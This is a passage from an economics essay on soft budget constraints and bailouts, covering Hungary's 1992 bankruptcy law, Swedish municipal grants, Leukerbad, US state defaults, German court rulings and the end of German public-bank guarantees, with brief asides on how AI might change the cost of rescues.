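The same quarrel would also stop a good project that needed a second round of funding. Huang and Xu therefore expect firms to finance safe projects alone and share risky ones, as venture capital investors commonly do. The arrangement works only if finishing a project is expensive. If AI cut the cost of finishing from 4 to 2, the coin toss would be profitable, and the two firms would finish a project that had cost 6 and would earn 3 on average. Like the earlier point about two banks, this is an inference from the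 model.

Guo later looked for this pattern among drug companies, measuring disruptive innovation by counting new molecular entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient that the US regulator had not approved before. Companies with more research alliances with small independent firms invented more of these drugs. The finding fits Huang and Xu's theory, but alliances are only a stand-in for a hard budget constraint. A company with better scientists might also attract more partners and invent more drugs.

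Qian and Xu's argument suggests that better AI forecasting would be worth most to funders that find it hard to stop funding a project. In the example, raising accuracy from 60% to 95% is worth 51 to the funder that always pays again, because at 60% it would back nothing, and 35 to the funder that can refuse. But an AI that learns from past projects would presumably forecast best in fields with many precedents, where central funders already did comparatively well.

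### Unpaid bills and the collective gamble

In Hungary, the government cut open subsidies from 12% of GDP to under 3%. Firms financed themselves instead by taking delivery of goods and not paying for them. Their suppliers then failed to pay their own suppliers, and so on down the chain. Kornai calls this forced credit. At the end of 1989, 314 firms were owed a total of 73 billion forints in large overdue bills. By April 1992, 1,143 firms were owed 197 billion.

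Suppliers could have taken their debtors to court, but few did. Mitchell (1991), writing while the arrears were still growing, argued that if everyone expects a bailout and knows that the government cannot force every firm into bankruptcy, it may be rational for everyone to wait rather than start proceedings.

In Enrico Perotti's model, which Maskin and Xu summarise, an attempt to harden budget constraints can cause a bailout. When the government tightens bank credit to force firms to reform, they run short of cash. Those that have not reformed cannot find better customers, so they sell on credit to buyers who may never pay, which pushes more firms towards insolvency. Once enough firms are insolvent, managers expect the government to rescue them all, and even managers who could have reformed prefer to gamble on the rescue.

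A hypothetical example shows how expecting a rescue can make one more likely. A manager loses 3, in effort and unpopularity, if he reforms his firm, and 10 if it closes. The government can let a few firms close, but it will rescue them all if 40 out of 100 are insolvent. A manager who puts the chance of a collective rescue at 50% expects to lose 5 by doing nothing, so he reforms. At 80%, he expects to lose only 2, so he waits. Every manager who waits makes the rescue more likely, and the others can see this. The managers of the same 100 firms may therefore all reform or all wait, depending on what they expect each other to do.

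Hungary's figures fit the early steps of the argument. Bank credit to firms fell from 144 billion forints in 1990 to 121 billion in 1991, while large overdue bills between firms rose from 91 billion to 160 billion. The figures cannot show whether managers were gambling or had run out of money when their markets collapsed.

Many hospitals or councils could make the same gamble without coordinating, each putting off the same repairs because it expects AI to make the work cheap. They could then all fail together, and refusing to rescue them all would be much harder than refusing to rescue one. No one has observed this happening.

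### The automatic trigger

Hungary's parliament tried to end creditors' waiting by taking the decision to start proceedings away from them. Under a law that took effect on 1 January 1992, the manager of any firm with a debt more than 90 days overdue had to file for reorganisation or liquidation, regardless of the size of the debt or who the creditor was. Gray, Schlorke and Szanyi's *Hungary's bankruptcy experience, 1992-93* gives the deadline for filing as eight days. A manager who failed to file could be personally liable for the damage, under what Hungarians called the harakiri clause.

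The law also benefited managers who filed for reorganisation. Their firm got three months' protection from its creditors, and they kept their jobs and had the first chance to propose a plan. But if even one creditor rejected the plan, the case became a liquidation.

The wave of filings began in April 1992, 90 days after Hungary's bankruptcy law took effect. Firms and creditors filed 10,184 liquidation cases that year, and *Creditors' Crucial Role in Corporate Governance* (Gray 1997) puts the total for 1992 and 1993 at some 17,000 liquidations and 5,000 reorganisations. Each month from April to December 1992 had more liquidation filings than the total number of liquidations the courts had announced from September 1986 to the end of 1988. The finance ministry estimated that the firms in proceedings begun in 1992 produced 25% of GDP and 35% of exports, and employed over 800,000 people. The main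 court in Budapest had eight bankruptcy judges for 15,000 cases.

Even so, the process sorted firms fairly well. Gray, Schlorke and Szanyi followed 117 manufacturing firms and published the results in Hungarian in *A csődtörvény tapasztalatai Magyarországon* (1996). Among the large firms, debts were 70% of assets for those that reached agreement with their creditors, 188% for those that went straight into liquidation, and 302% for those that tried to reorganise and failed. Firms that reached agreement were also losing less money. Reorganisations took about eight months on average. Liquidations took longer, and only one of the 50 in the sample had finished by the end of 1994. The sample deliberately included many large firms, and only about 40% of the firms approached agreed to take part, so the percentages do not describe the whole bankruptcy wave.

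Sorting firms well inside the courts did not keep viable firms out of bankruptcy proceedings. Any overdue debt was enough to trigger proceedings, so a sound business could end up in them because its own customers had not paid. Other firms lost trading partners. Bonin and Schaffer (1995), in *Banks, firms, bad debts and bankruptcy in Hungary 1991-4*, report that most of the 200 manufacturing firms in a 1994 survey had been creditors in another firm's bankruptcy and had lost both suppliers and sales as a result.

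In September 1993, after less than two years, Hungary's parliament removed both the duty to file and the automatic protection from creditors. Filings for reorganisation fell sharply in 1994, although Gray and colleagues note that the economy was improving by then and most of the worst firms had already filed. Managers had been required to file, but parliament was still free to change the law and did so when the costs became too high.

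### Did the trigger harden anything?

Overdue bills between firms fell quickly after April 1992. By Kornai's figures, they dropped from 197 billion forints to 104 billion in December, while Szanyi gives 74 billion. Both economists credit the bankruptcies with improving financial discipline.

Bonin and Schaffer (1999) argue instead, in *Revisiting Hungary's Bankruptcy Episode*, that banks and other firms were already imposing hard budget constraints before the bankruptcy trigger, and that the trigger mainly worsened a credit shortage and disrupted the economy. Their 1995 paper supports this with company accounts. Banks reported far more bad loans in 1992, but the share of bank credit held by very unprofitable firms hardly changed. Bonin and Schaffer infer that the banks were uncovering old bad loans rather than making new ones.

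Szanyi replies that less than 40% of the corporate debt on banks' books in 1992 dated from before the transition, and that some of the newer borrowing was old debt that had been renewed. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Bonin and Schaffer treat a bad loan from the 1980s as inherited, while Szanyi thinks a bank that keeps renewing it is still rescuing the borrower.

They also disagree about what the fall in overdue bills means. Bonin and Schaffer called it a statistical illusion, because banks stopped reporting debts as bad while the law protected the debtor. That could explain part of the fall in 1992. It explains less of the low total at the end of 1993, which was still only 99 billion forints after most of the three-month protections had expired. But a bill also disappears from the statistics when the creditor gives up on it, and Szanyi accepts that nobody knows how much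 the banks collected.

A panel of 150 large industrial firms that avoided liquidation gives Bonin and Schaffer some support, because these firms were already shrinking before the trigger existed. Szanyi, who helped build the panel, reports that their sales fell by almost 40% in 1991, before the law, and by only about 5% afterwards. They shed workers steadily throughout, and by 1993 they employed half as many people as in 1989. New accounting and banking laws and faster privatisation arrived at about the same time as the trigger, and there is no group of similar firms that escaped it, so nobody can isolate its effect.

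### How rescue came back through other channels

Firms that paid their suppliers more promptly often stopped paying the state. Unpaid social-security contributions, excluding fines and interest, rose from 47 billion forints in 1991 to 115 billion in 1993. This increase of 68 billion is slightly larger than the 61 billion fall in large overdue bills between firms from November 1991 to December 1993. The comparison is rough because the two series do not cover the same firms and prices were rising by about 23% in 1992. Szanyi nevertheless concludes that firms moved their debts to the state, the least efficient debt collector. A handful of state bodies owed much of the money. The railways alone owed over 7 billion forints, and at times even the tax authority was several hundred million behind. The arrears stopped growing in about 1995, when the state began to collect more seriously.

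The bankruptcy courts became another channel for rescuing firms, one that needed no minister's approval. The pay rules encouraged liquidators to keep firms running, and after the 1993 amendment, liquidation largely took over the role of reorganisation. Franks and Lóránth, in *A Study of Inefficient Going Concerns in Bankruptcy*, found that most of the bankrupt Hungarian firms in their sample stayed open. Three quarters of those eventually closed anyway, and creditors recovered much less than they would have without the delay. Franks and Lóránth blame weak court supervision as well as the pay rules.

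The Hungarian state also rescued the banks, putting new capital into them four times between 1991 and 1994. Gray says it did little else to change how they were run. It ordered no thorough independent audits and gave bank managers no strong incentive to raise the value of their banks. Repeated rescues can also soften borrowers' budget constraints, since a bank that expects the state to cover its losses has less reason to pursue unpaid loans.

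Poland recapitalized its state banks only once, and attached conditions. The banks could not lend more to problem borrowers, had to set up bad-loan departments, and faced repeated outside audits. Gray judges that this did more to stop the banks deteriorating and made them more eager to collect debts. The effect on borrowers was weaker. In the first two years of debtors' agreements with the banks, layoffs slowed and average operating profitability fell.

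Tougher terms for bank managers can also backfire. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Philippe Aghion, Patrick Bolton and Steven Fries in which a bank manager who expects to lose his job in a rescue hides bad loans by renewing them, which softens the budget constraints of the bank's borrowers. By contrast, a manager who expects to stay is too quick to liquidate firms and exaggerates how much new capital the bank needs. The model's remedy is for the government to buy bad loans at a price that varies with how many the bank declares, so that a healthy bank gains nothing by overstating them.

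The government also rescued some firms directly. Szanyi counts one or two dozen and thinks they were too few to harm the policy's credibility. That may be true for the thousands of small firms that had no hope of rescue. But the government chose important firms, so the manager of another important firm could reasonably expect the same treatment. Kornai wanted the law to fix the criteria for any rescue in advance, with a firm end date and full publicity, because he thought managers would judge the government by what it did over several years, not by what it promised.

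## Local governments in Sweden and Switzerland

Swedish municipalities are a better test of how a government's record of rescues shapes behaviour than Hungarian firms, for which too much else was changing at once. For 19 years Sweden's central government rescued some municipalities repeatedly and others hardly ever, so economists can check whether those with more reason to expect a rescue borrowed more.

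### The Swedish grants

A Swedish municipality runs schools and elderly care, and pays for most of this with an income tax whose rate it sets. From 1974 to 1992, a municipality in financial trouble could ask the central government for an extra grant. Pettersson-Lidbom and Wiklund (2002), in *Att hålla balansen*, put the total for these grants at nearly 6 billion kronor in 1991 prices. Only 8% of municipalities never received a grant, while Bräcke, Åre and Berg received one every year.

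The grants were supposed to help with problems outside a municipality's control, such as a shrinking population or the cost of taking children to distant schools. But Per Pettersson-Lidbom and Matz Dahlberg found that much of the money had gone to municipalities that had caused their own difficulties. Party politics mattered too. After the Social Democrats returned to power in 1982, the share going to municipalities run by centre-right parties fell from 25% to 6% in a year. When the centre-right took over the national government in 1991, that share rose from 10% to 40%. A council could reasonably conclude that getting help did not depend on careful budgeting.

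### Estimating an expectation

Comparing the debts of rescued and unrescued municipalities would prove little about how expecting a rescue affects debt, since a large debt is itself a reason for a rescue. Also, no one asked councillors at the time how likely they thought a grant was. In *An Empirical Approach for Evaluating Soft Budget Constraints*, Pettersson-Lidbom and Dahlberg (2003) addressed both problems with instrumental variables, a method that looks for an outside influence on councillors' expectations and uses only that influence to estimate the effect on debt.

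They assumed that councils forecast rationally, so that their expectations are right on average. They then needed something that a council could see in advance and that affected its borrowing only by changing its chance of a rescue. They tried the council's own past rescues and those of its geographical neighbours. The method first predicts each council's chance of a rescue from this history, then tests whether councils with a higher predicted chance have more debt.

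Suppose, with invented numbers, that municipalities whose neighbours are often rescued get a grant 60% of the time and owe 108 per inhabitant. Otherwise similar municipalities, whose neighbours are seldom rescued, get a grant 20% of the time and owe 100. Debt is 8 higher where the chance of rescue is 40 percentage points higher, so at the same rate it would be 20 higher where the chance is 100 points higher. A municipality certain of rescue would then owe 116 per inhabitant, 21% more than the 96 owed by one with no chance of rescue.

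Using 1,697 grants to 286 municipalities, Pettersson-Lidbom and Dahlberg estimated that certainty of rescue raises a municipality's debt by 6–10% when the expectation is based on its own past. The effect was about four times as large when the expectation was based on its neighbours' past. In *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint*, Pettersson-Lidbom (2010) again used the neighbours' history, this time with 1,408 grants from 1979 to 1992. He found that going from a hard to a soft budget constraint raised a municipality's debt by more than 20% on average, or about 3.5% of its residents' total income.

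The main doubt is whether grants to neighbours show how much a municipality expects to be rescued. If a sawmill closes, several municipalities around it may lose tax revenue, borrow more and apply for grants. A neighbour's grant would then predict a municipality's debt even if no councillor expected a rescue. Researchers can adjust for incomes and population, but not for local shocks they don't observe. A municipality's own past grants are no more reliable as a measure. They also provide cash, which reduces the need to borrow, and this may be one reason why the estimates based on them are smaller. Because the two approaches give estimates that differ fourfold, the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

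The size of the effect is also puzzling because the implied extra debt is much larger than the grants. Pettersson-Lidbom and Wiklund's figures imply an average debt of about 10,800 kronor per inhabitant, so 20% more debt would be about 22 million kronor in a municipality of 10,000 people. The average grant was about 3.5 million. Councils may have expected grants for many years in a row, as some received, or a much larger rescue if things went badly wrong. If they expected neither, the estimate is too high.

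Extra borrowing can be worthwhile, for example when a municipality borrows for a school it needs. In Westermark's (2006) model, adding bailouts to a system that evens out municipal incomes shares risk more efficiently than that system alone. Pettersson-Lidbom estimated how much more municipalities borrowed, but not how much of the extra borrowing left their residents worse off.

The neighbour result, if it holds, suggests that a council can start relying on rescue without having been rescued itself. If a ministry sent AI agents to rebuild one council's neglected computer systems for free, nearby councils might put off their own repairs. This is an inference, since the Swedish councils saw their neighbours receive grants rather than AI help.

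### When aid came with conditions

Sweden abolished the extra grants in 1993. In 1999, the government offered new aid to municipalities that would struggle to comply with a coming balanced-budget law. Applicants had received a median of 10 of the old grants, compared with 4 for non-applicants. In 1974, applicants owed about 3,500 kronor less per inhabitant than non-applicants, but by 1998 they owed about 4,000 kronor more.

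Pettersson-Lidbom and Wiklund saw this as a sign that earlier rescues had caused the later trouble. They argued that the applicants' smaller tax bases and loss of residents could not explain a growing debt, because neither disadvantage had grown over the period. But steady decline can produce rising debt per head, since a municipality that loses people at a steady rate has fewer inhabitants to share its debt each year and may be left running half-empty schools. The comparison also starts from municipalities that were in difficulty in 1999, and one would expect their debts to have risen more than average.

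This time the government attached conditions. It admitted 36 of the 59 applicants, and each had to cut agreed costs and balance its budget to receive the full grant, which averaged 4% of a year's costs. Jens Dietrichson and Lina Maria Ellegård compared each admitted municipality with a weighted mix of others that had followed a similar path before the programme. They found no sign that the aid had weakened financial discipline and some evidence that it had strengthened it. The evidence for lasting cost cuts is weak, because about a third of the municipalities accounted for them and the average effect became statistically insignificant when neighbouring municipalities were left out of the comparison. Participating municipalities may also have been unusually willing to change. Still, the result fits the prediction that a rescue does less harm when its recipients have to give something up.

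Balanced-budget laws without penalties had little effect in Sweden. One was in force from 1978 to 1991, and Pettersson-Lidbom and Wiklund found that fiscal discipline seemed to improve after parliament repealed it, though an economic crisis was also forcing cuts by then. A new law applied in full from 2000, but only about two thirds of municipalities complied that year.

During the pandemic, the government raised general grants to all municipalities and regions by 36 billion kronor, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *General government grants as a stabilisation policy instrument* (2025). A general grant does not depend on a municipality having a deficit, so it gives councils less reason to run one than a targeted bailout would. But Swedish municipalities cannot go into liquidation, and lenders have not seen the state refuse to help one that could not pay.

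### Leukerbad

The insolvency of Leukerbad, a spa resort in the Swiss canton of Valais, became public in 1998. The municipality then had 1,700 inhabitants and a million overnight stays a year, according to Christian Melly, an official of the canton. Its president had spent years putting millions into the resort. The municipality and the companies it owned owed over 300 million francs, or more than 175,000 for each inhabitant.

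Swiss municipalities have wide freedom to manage their own finances, but the canton supervises them. According to a judgment reproduced by the legal database Omnilex, cantonal inspectors reported that Leukerbad was breaking the rules on loans. One report went to the head of the canton's finance department and to its interior department, but nothing happened straight away. In March 1997 the inspectors repeated the finding in their annual report to the cantonal parliament and government. Leukerbad had been looking for new forms of credit since 1993, partly through brokers. By September 1999 it was under forced administration, and Hotel Online's *Leukerbad, Well-Known Holiday Resort in the Matterhorn Valley, for Sale* (1999) reported a search for buyers for its businesses.

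Valais had a strong reason to rescue Leukerbad, because the trouble was spreading and refusing could hurt municipalities that had borrowed sensibly. A central body that raises loans for Swiss municipalities (ESG, by its German initials) took legal action against another resort, Zermatt, over a 5 million franc loan that was more than nine months overdue. Swissinfo reported that the lender also withdrew a planned loan of more than 100 million francs to municipalities and warned that others in Valais could soon be bankrupt.

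ESG had also lent to Leukerbad, and it sued the canton for damages, arguing that the cantonal authorities should have intervened before the municipality's finances collapsed. The Federal Supreme Court dismissed the claim on 3 July 2003. According to Omnilex's *No state liability for Leukerbad municipal debt oversight*, the judges accepted that ESG was entitled to sue and had done so in time, but held that a canton's supervision of its municipalities creates no duty towards the municipalities' creditors.

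Leukerbad had also sued the canton, and lost on the same day. This second judgment makes the refusal look firmer. According to Omnilex's *Municipality’s damages claim against canton dismissed for own fault*, the court agreed that Valais had breached its supervisory duty, at the latest when it failed to react to the 1996 inspection report, but still rejected the claim because of the municipality's own conduct. The creditors wrote off a large part of what Leukerbad owed them.

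### What the ruling did to borrowing costs

If lenders believe that a canton will pay its municipalities' debts, they should treat those debts as partly the canton's own and charge it more interest. *Sovereign Bond Market Reactions to No-Bailout Clauses and Fiscal Rules* (Feld, Kalb and colleagues, 2017) tested this on cantonal bonds from 1981 to 2007, using the risk premium, which is the extra interest a borrower pays because lenders think it might default. After the 2003 judgment, cantons' premiums fell by about 0.26 percentage points. An earlier version, *Sovereign Bond Market Reactions to Fiscal Rules and No-Bailout Clauses* (2013), used 288 bonds and estimated a fall of about 0.25 percentage points.

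Premiums could have fallen after the ruling for other reasons. Credit was getting cheaper for many borrowers around the world between 2003 and 2007, and the ruling applied to every canton, so none could serve as an unaffected comparison. Feld and colleagues also found that cantons whose municipalities were in poor financial shape paid higher premiums before the ruling, and that this link disappeared afterwards. That is harder to explain by general optimism among lenders, which would have lowered premiums but would not obviously have made lenders stop caring about municipal finances.

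The Swiss cantons had therefore been paying for a guarantee that they had never formally given. A government that leaves lenders unsure whether it would step in may think it has avoided a commitment, while its taxpayers already bear part of the cost through higher interest. Feld and colleagues measured what lenders charged the cantons, which does not show whether municipalities became more careful. The Swedish evidence covers how local governments borrow when they expect a rescue, and the Swiss evidence how lenders react when a court rules one out. No study in either country traces how refusing a rescue affects lenders and, through them, the way councils run their services.

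### The American states in the 1840s

A much larger refusal of a bailout took place in the United States. In the 1830s, American states borrowed heavily to build canals and railways and to set up banks. Many did not raise taxes to pay the interest because they expected tolls and dividends to cover it. Some English councils now similarly budget for savings from AI that they have yet to make. A depression then hit the United States, and between 1841 and 1843 eight states and the territory of Florida defaulted.

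The states' lenders had reason to hope for a rescue, because in 1790 the federal government had taken over the debts that states ran up in the War of Independence. Supporters of a new rescue proposed that it take over about 200 million dollars of state debt. Congress refused, even though the states' defaults had damaged the federal government's credit so badly that it failed to raise a loan in Europe in 1842.

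Most of the defaulting states resumed payment within a few years, several by introducing or raising property taxes. Mississippi and Florida repudiated bonds. Voters also began to restrict what their legislatures could borrow. New York had not defaulted, but its constitution of 1846 allowed only small debts for ordinary purposes. Larger debts required a law that named a single project, imposed a tax big enough to repay the loan within 18 years, and won a majority in a public vote.

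These limits were commitment devices that states imposed on themselves after seeing that nobody else would pay. They also had features that the Swedish laws lacked. Pettersson-Lidbom and Wiklund's review of research on American states concludes that balanced-budget rules work best when they apply to the actual result as well as the plan, when they are in the constitution, and when a body outside the legislature's control enforces them. It is less certain that the federal refusal caused the new limits, because voters had just lived through a depression and watched expensive canals fail, and they might have turned against public borrowing anyway.

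### Germany's constitutional court

In Germany, a court first made rescue more likely. Bremen and Saarland were two small states with declining industries and heavy debts. In May 1992 the Federal Constitutional Court held that both were in an extreme budgetary emergency, and that the federation and the other states had a constitutional duty to help them. From 1994 to 2004 the federal government paid them special grants totalling about 15 billion euros, meant to bring their debts under control, but Bremen owed more at the end than at the beginning.

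Berlin, which had debts of around 60 billion euros, asked the court for similar help, but the court refused in October 2006. The judges said that federal aid was only for a state that had exhausted every other option and could not carry out its constitutional tasks without it. Berlin could still cut its spending, which was higher than Hamburg's in several areas, and sell assets, including housing companies.

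The German refusal was weaker than the Swiss one. The Swiss judges held that supervision gave creditors no claim on the canton, while the German judges kept the duty to rescue but raised the threshold for it. A lender could therefore still expect the federation to help if Berlin's finances became bad enough. Berlin went on paying its debts in full, and the rating agency Fitch kept it in its highest category.

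Aid soon resumed in another form. In 2009 Germany wrote a strict limit on new borrowing into its constitution. To help five indebted states, including Berlin, prepare for it, the federation and the states agreed to pay them 800 million euros a year from 2011 to 2019. Much like Sweden's conditional grants, the payments depended on the states reducing their deficits. Bremen and Saarland were promised 400 million euros a year each from 2020.

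### Why lenders believed some refusals

A no-bailout rule is a law, treaty clause or court ruling that either frees a higher authority from paying a lower one's debts or forbids it to pay them. The Leukerbad judgment freed the canton of Valais from liability but did not stop it from paying. A rule that only removes liability helps a government that wants to refuse but fears that creditors will force it to pay. It helps much less when the government would rather pay once the crisis comes, which is the usual difficulty with soft budget constraints.

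The European Union's treaty says that member states are not liable for one another's debts, yet in 2010 the other euro countries lent Greece money to keep it from defaulting. The European Court of Justice held in 2012 that loans of this sort can be lawful if the borrower remains responsible for its own debts and the conditions push it towards sound budgets.

The cantonal government could have reversed a minister's decision to please an angry lender or save a local employer, but it could not change the Federal Supreme Court's judgment, so lenders had no reason to lobby the canton for a different answer. A court's independence makes its decision believable whether it refuses a bailout or orders one, and Germany's equally independent judges told the federation to pay in 1992. Congress refused a bailout without any court ruling, though it could have changed its mind at the next session.

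In both the American and Swiss cases, creditors lost money or had to wait for it. A lender that has written off a loan to one municipality has good reason to examine the next more closely, and to charge more or refuse to lend while the debt is still small. Berlin's lenders took no loss, so the 2006 ruling gave them much less reason to change how they lent. Refusing a bailout persuades people because it is painful, which also explains why governments rarely do it. A government that avoids the pain leaves its promise not to bail out borrowers untested.

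A government can more easily refuse to rescue a local government that can raise its own money. The American states could tax property, and Swiss municipalities levy their own income taxes. German states could set very few tax rates, although Berlin and Bremen, being cities as well as states, also controlled some municipal taxes. Kortelainen and Lapointe (2019), in *Inefficiencies in the Financing of Finnish County Governments*, add that refusal is politically harder when a local government depends on central grants, because it can blame the central government for its deficits, especially in health care, which voters care a great deal about. They warn that it may be impossible to promise never to rescue such services, and suggest setting the conditions of a rescue in advance.

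Swedish municipalities had the power to tax during the years of extra grants, but they still borrowed more when they expected help. Taxes bring in just over 70% of municipal revenue, according to Kommuninvest's *Exceptionally good creditworthiness*, and each municipality sets its own rate. The power to tax makes it less harmful to refuse a municipality help, but it does not remove the need to refuse.

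With so few cases, nobody can measure how much each of these conditions contributed, but the cases do suggest one way AI might harden a budget constraint. Refusing a bailout is expensive partly because schools or water supplies might stop working. In the invented example at the start, letting a firm close cost the government 15 million and saving it cost 10 million. Suppose the government faces the same choice with an insolvent council, but AI agents can keep basic services running so cheaply that refusal costs only 8 million. The government would then prefer to leave the council's creditors with their losses, and lenders could work this out before making the loan. AI would not make a bailout cheaper in the same way, because creditors want to be repaid in money. No government has yet tried this, and it would work only if the help reached residents without sparing the lenders and the councillors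 who ran up the debt.

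## German public banks and the largest banks after 2008

Swedish councils borrowed more when they expected a rescue, but their debt does not show how much risk they were taking. Bank loans show this better, because researchers can estimate from each borrower's accounts how likely it is to default. Germany's public banks are a good test case. Their owners had to cover all their losses until 2005, when the guarantees ended under a 2001 agreement between the German government and the European Commission.

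### The German guarantees

Germany has two kinds of public bank. The savings banks, which numbered about 450, belong to local governments and lend to nearby households and small firms, mostly out of customers' deposits. The eleven Landesbanken belonged to the federal states and the savings banks. They raised money on the bond markets and lent it to larger companies.

Two legal duties protected all the public banks. Under Anstaltslast, a bank's owners had to give it enough capital to stay in business. Under Gewährträgerhaftung, they had to pay its creditors if the bank could not. In Euromoney's *Fine distinctions, horrible outcomes*, Karl-Heinz Boos of the private banks' association pointed out that creditors would never need to claim repayment from the owners, who had to put in new capital long before that. The banks' budget constraints were therefore extremely soft, and they could borrow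 very cheaply.

Private banks complained to the European Commission in 1999 that the state guarantees for public banks were illegal state aid. The Commission's *EU Agree Plan Ending State Aid to Public Banks* (2002) sets out the terms Germany accepted. Owners would no longer have to provide funds, and every public bank had to be able to become insolvent. Debts that existed on 18 July 2001 stayed guaranteed until they matured. Debts taken on over the next four years were guaranteed only if they matured by the end of 2015. Anything borrowed after 18 July 2005 had no guarantee.

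Rival banks had wanted no transition period and believed the Landesbanken were pressing for a ten-year one, according to Agence Europe's *European Banking Federation vigorously opposes ten year transition period for Landesbanken* (2001). The four-year transition was meant to let the German system adjust without becoming unstable, as Agence Europe's *Germany and Commission cross new stage over state guarantees to public banks* explains.

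### Why an end date can cause a last rush

Ending a guarantee has two opposing effects on a bank's risk-taking. The bank's lenders can now lose money, so they watch it more closely and charge more if it takes risks. But the bank also loses its cheap funding. This lowers the value of its future profits, which economists call its franchise value, so the bank has less to lose and less reason to be careful.

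When the end date is some years away, the two effects occur at different times. In an example with invented numbers, a bank can hold a safe portfolio that earns 2 for certain, or it can take a gamble that has an even chance of earning 10 or ruining the bank and leaving lenders 8 short. Counting the lenders' losses, the gamble earns only 1 on average, so it is worse than the safe portfolio. But the bank's owners care about their own earnings plus the future profits they keep if the bank survives.

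| Stage | Future profits | Owners' result if safe | Owners' result if they gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee is permanent | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| End announced, new debt still guaranteed | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Guarantee has ended | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Once the guarantee has ended, lenders charge an extra 8, paid only if the bank survives, to cover their losses if it fails. A successful gamble then earns the owners only 2, so they stop gambling. They gamble only between the announcement and the end of the guarantee, when their expected future profits have already fallen but the guarantee still covers lenders' losses. The bank would have stayed safe throughout if the guarantee had ended on the day of the announcement, or if the announcement had left future profits above 6. A final period of gambling is therefore most likely at the banks that lose the most future profit.

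With a permanent guarantee, the bank in the example is careful because it does not want to lose a valuable privilege. Salcedo, Sultanum and Zhou (2025) make a related argument in *A crises-bailouts game* about long-running relationships, such as one between a government and a large company. If preventing a crisis costs the company more than the crisis would, it will not take care even when it is sure that nobody will bail it out. A promise of future help and lenient treatment in return for a long run without crises can then make it more careful. In their model the company still sometimes neglects its duty, so crises are rarer than without the promise but more common than would be ideal. The German guarantees, by contrast, gave a savings bank the same protection whatever its record.

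### Savings banks became more careful

Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, studied 452 savings banks before and after 2001, with 877 other German banks as a control group. They measured risk with a Z-score, which combines figures from a firm's accounts, such as profits, debts and sales, into one number. Higher scores mean safer firms.

The 2010 version of the paper by Gropp and colleagues covers 87,702 business customers. After 2001, the average borrower's Z-score was 7.5% higher and the average loan was 17.2% smaller. Borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more interest, even though they were safer. Germany was in recession in 2002 and 2003, so the firms applying for loans were probably getting riskier. The savings banks seem to have turned away the riskiest applicants, and their share of lending to companies fell from about 22% to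 21%.

Gropp and colleagues also calculated a Z-score for each bank, which measures how far it is from insolvency. On a logarithmic scale, the scores of savings banks rose from 3.18 to 3.68 after they lost the guarantee, while those of the other banks, the control group, fell from 4.26 to 3.62. Savings banks had taken more risk than their competitors while they had the guarantee, and took about the same amount afterwards.

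Savings banks with the riskiest customers before 2001 improved the most. Their borrowers' average Z-score rose by 0.29, compared with 0.08 at the safer savings banks. Some of that difference may be chance, because banks that look unusually risky in one period include some that were unlucky, and those tend to look better later whether or not the guarantee changes. But Gropp and colleagues checked that the two groups had followed parallel trends before 2001.

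It is unclear why savings banks reacted so strongly, since the threat from lenders was mild. Deposit insurance still protected most of the money the banks used, and the extra interest that investors demanded on their bonds rose only from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points around the announcement. Managers may have responded instead to the risk of insolvency, which was not legally possible for a savings bank before 2001.

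### Landesbanken took more risk

*Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) examines the Landesbanken, which lost the same guarantees on the same dates. It uses data on 1,578 loans made to German companies between 1997 and 2008, nearly all of them shared among several banks. A Landesbank led or helped to lead about a quarter of the loans.

Before July 2001, companies that borrowed from Landesbanken were about as risky as those that borrowed elsewhere, and they paid similar interest. Afterwards the Z-scores of Landesbank borrowers fell by about 0.5 relative to the rest, which means they became riskier. Although riskier borrowers should pay more, Fischer and colleagues found that Landesbanken charged between 0.27 and 0.66 percentage points less than other banks, after adjusting for differences between loans. The Landesbanken also kept a larger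 share of their loans than before, so they were not simply passing the risk on.

Lending changed most at the Landesbanken that had the most to lose from the end of the guarantee. When it ended in 2005, individual banks' ratings fell by two to six notches. At the four banks whose ratings fell by at least four notches, borrowers became riskier and loans became cheaper relative to the other Landesbanken. Worse loans do not seem to explain these larger downgrades, because the agencies' ratings of how sound each bank was without outside support had hardly changed since 2001.

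The Landesbanken also issued large amounts of guaranteed debt while they still could. In the first half of 2005, just before the deadline, they issued more than twice as many bonds as in any earlier half-year. Sachsen LB, the Landesbank of Saxony, issued 15.8 times as much public debt in the four years after the agreement as in the two years before it, about an eightfold increase in its yearly rate. Across the eight banks in the study, those that expected the largest downgrades generally issued the most.

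Much of this money apparently went into securities abroad. By the end of 2006, Landesbanken had promised support worth 97 billion euros to investment vehicles that they kept off their balance sheets. One of these vehicles, Sachsen LB's Ormond Quay, held about 11.4 billion dollars of securities in July 2007, mostly backed by mortgages. Shareholders' money made up only 0.3% of its funding, and it had to renew most of the rest every month or so. It had the highest short-term rating only because Sachsen LB had promised to support it. Sachsen LB's commitments to such vehicles equalled more than a third of its assets and over seven times its own capital. From 2007 the Landesbanken needed bailouts, and in 2008 another Landesbank took over Sachsen LB.

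Other banks also bought American mortgage securities in those years without losing a guarantee, so the 2001 agreement cannot fully explain the Landesbanken's purchases. The Landesbanken's loans are better evidence because Fischer and colleagues compared them with other banks' loans in the same market. But a last rush before the guarantee ended does not by itself explain why the Landesbanken kept charging unusually low interest after July 2005, when their own lenders should have begun to discipline them. Fischer and colleagues argue that the banks had by then raised so much guaranteed money that they hardly needed to borrow at the new rates. Or their lenders may never have believed the guarantee had gone, since the Landesbanken were still large and state-owned, and the bailouts proved such lenders right.

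### What the Landesbanken could do that savings banks could not

The two studies seem to contradict each other because the banks they examined were in different positions. Savings banks funded themselves with local deposits and had little need to issue guaranteed bonds in advance. A Landesbank could sell billions in bonds to investors who relied on the credit of the state of Saxony or Bavaria rather than the bank's own. The transition let Landesbanken borrow for up to another decade on terms that everybody knew were about to disappear. This explanation is an inference, because neither study was designed to account for the difference.

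Fischer and colleagues conclude that governments should not grant long transition periods when they end guarantees. But if guarantees end immediately, a bank that depends on guaranteed bonds could fail the next time it has to renew them. The length of the transition may have been less of a weakness in the agreement than the lack of a ceiling on how much guaranteed debt a bank could issue. A ceiling based on each bank's debt in 2001 would have given the banks time to adjust without letting them build up more guaranteed debt.

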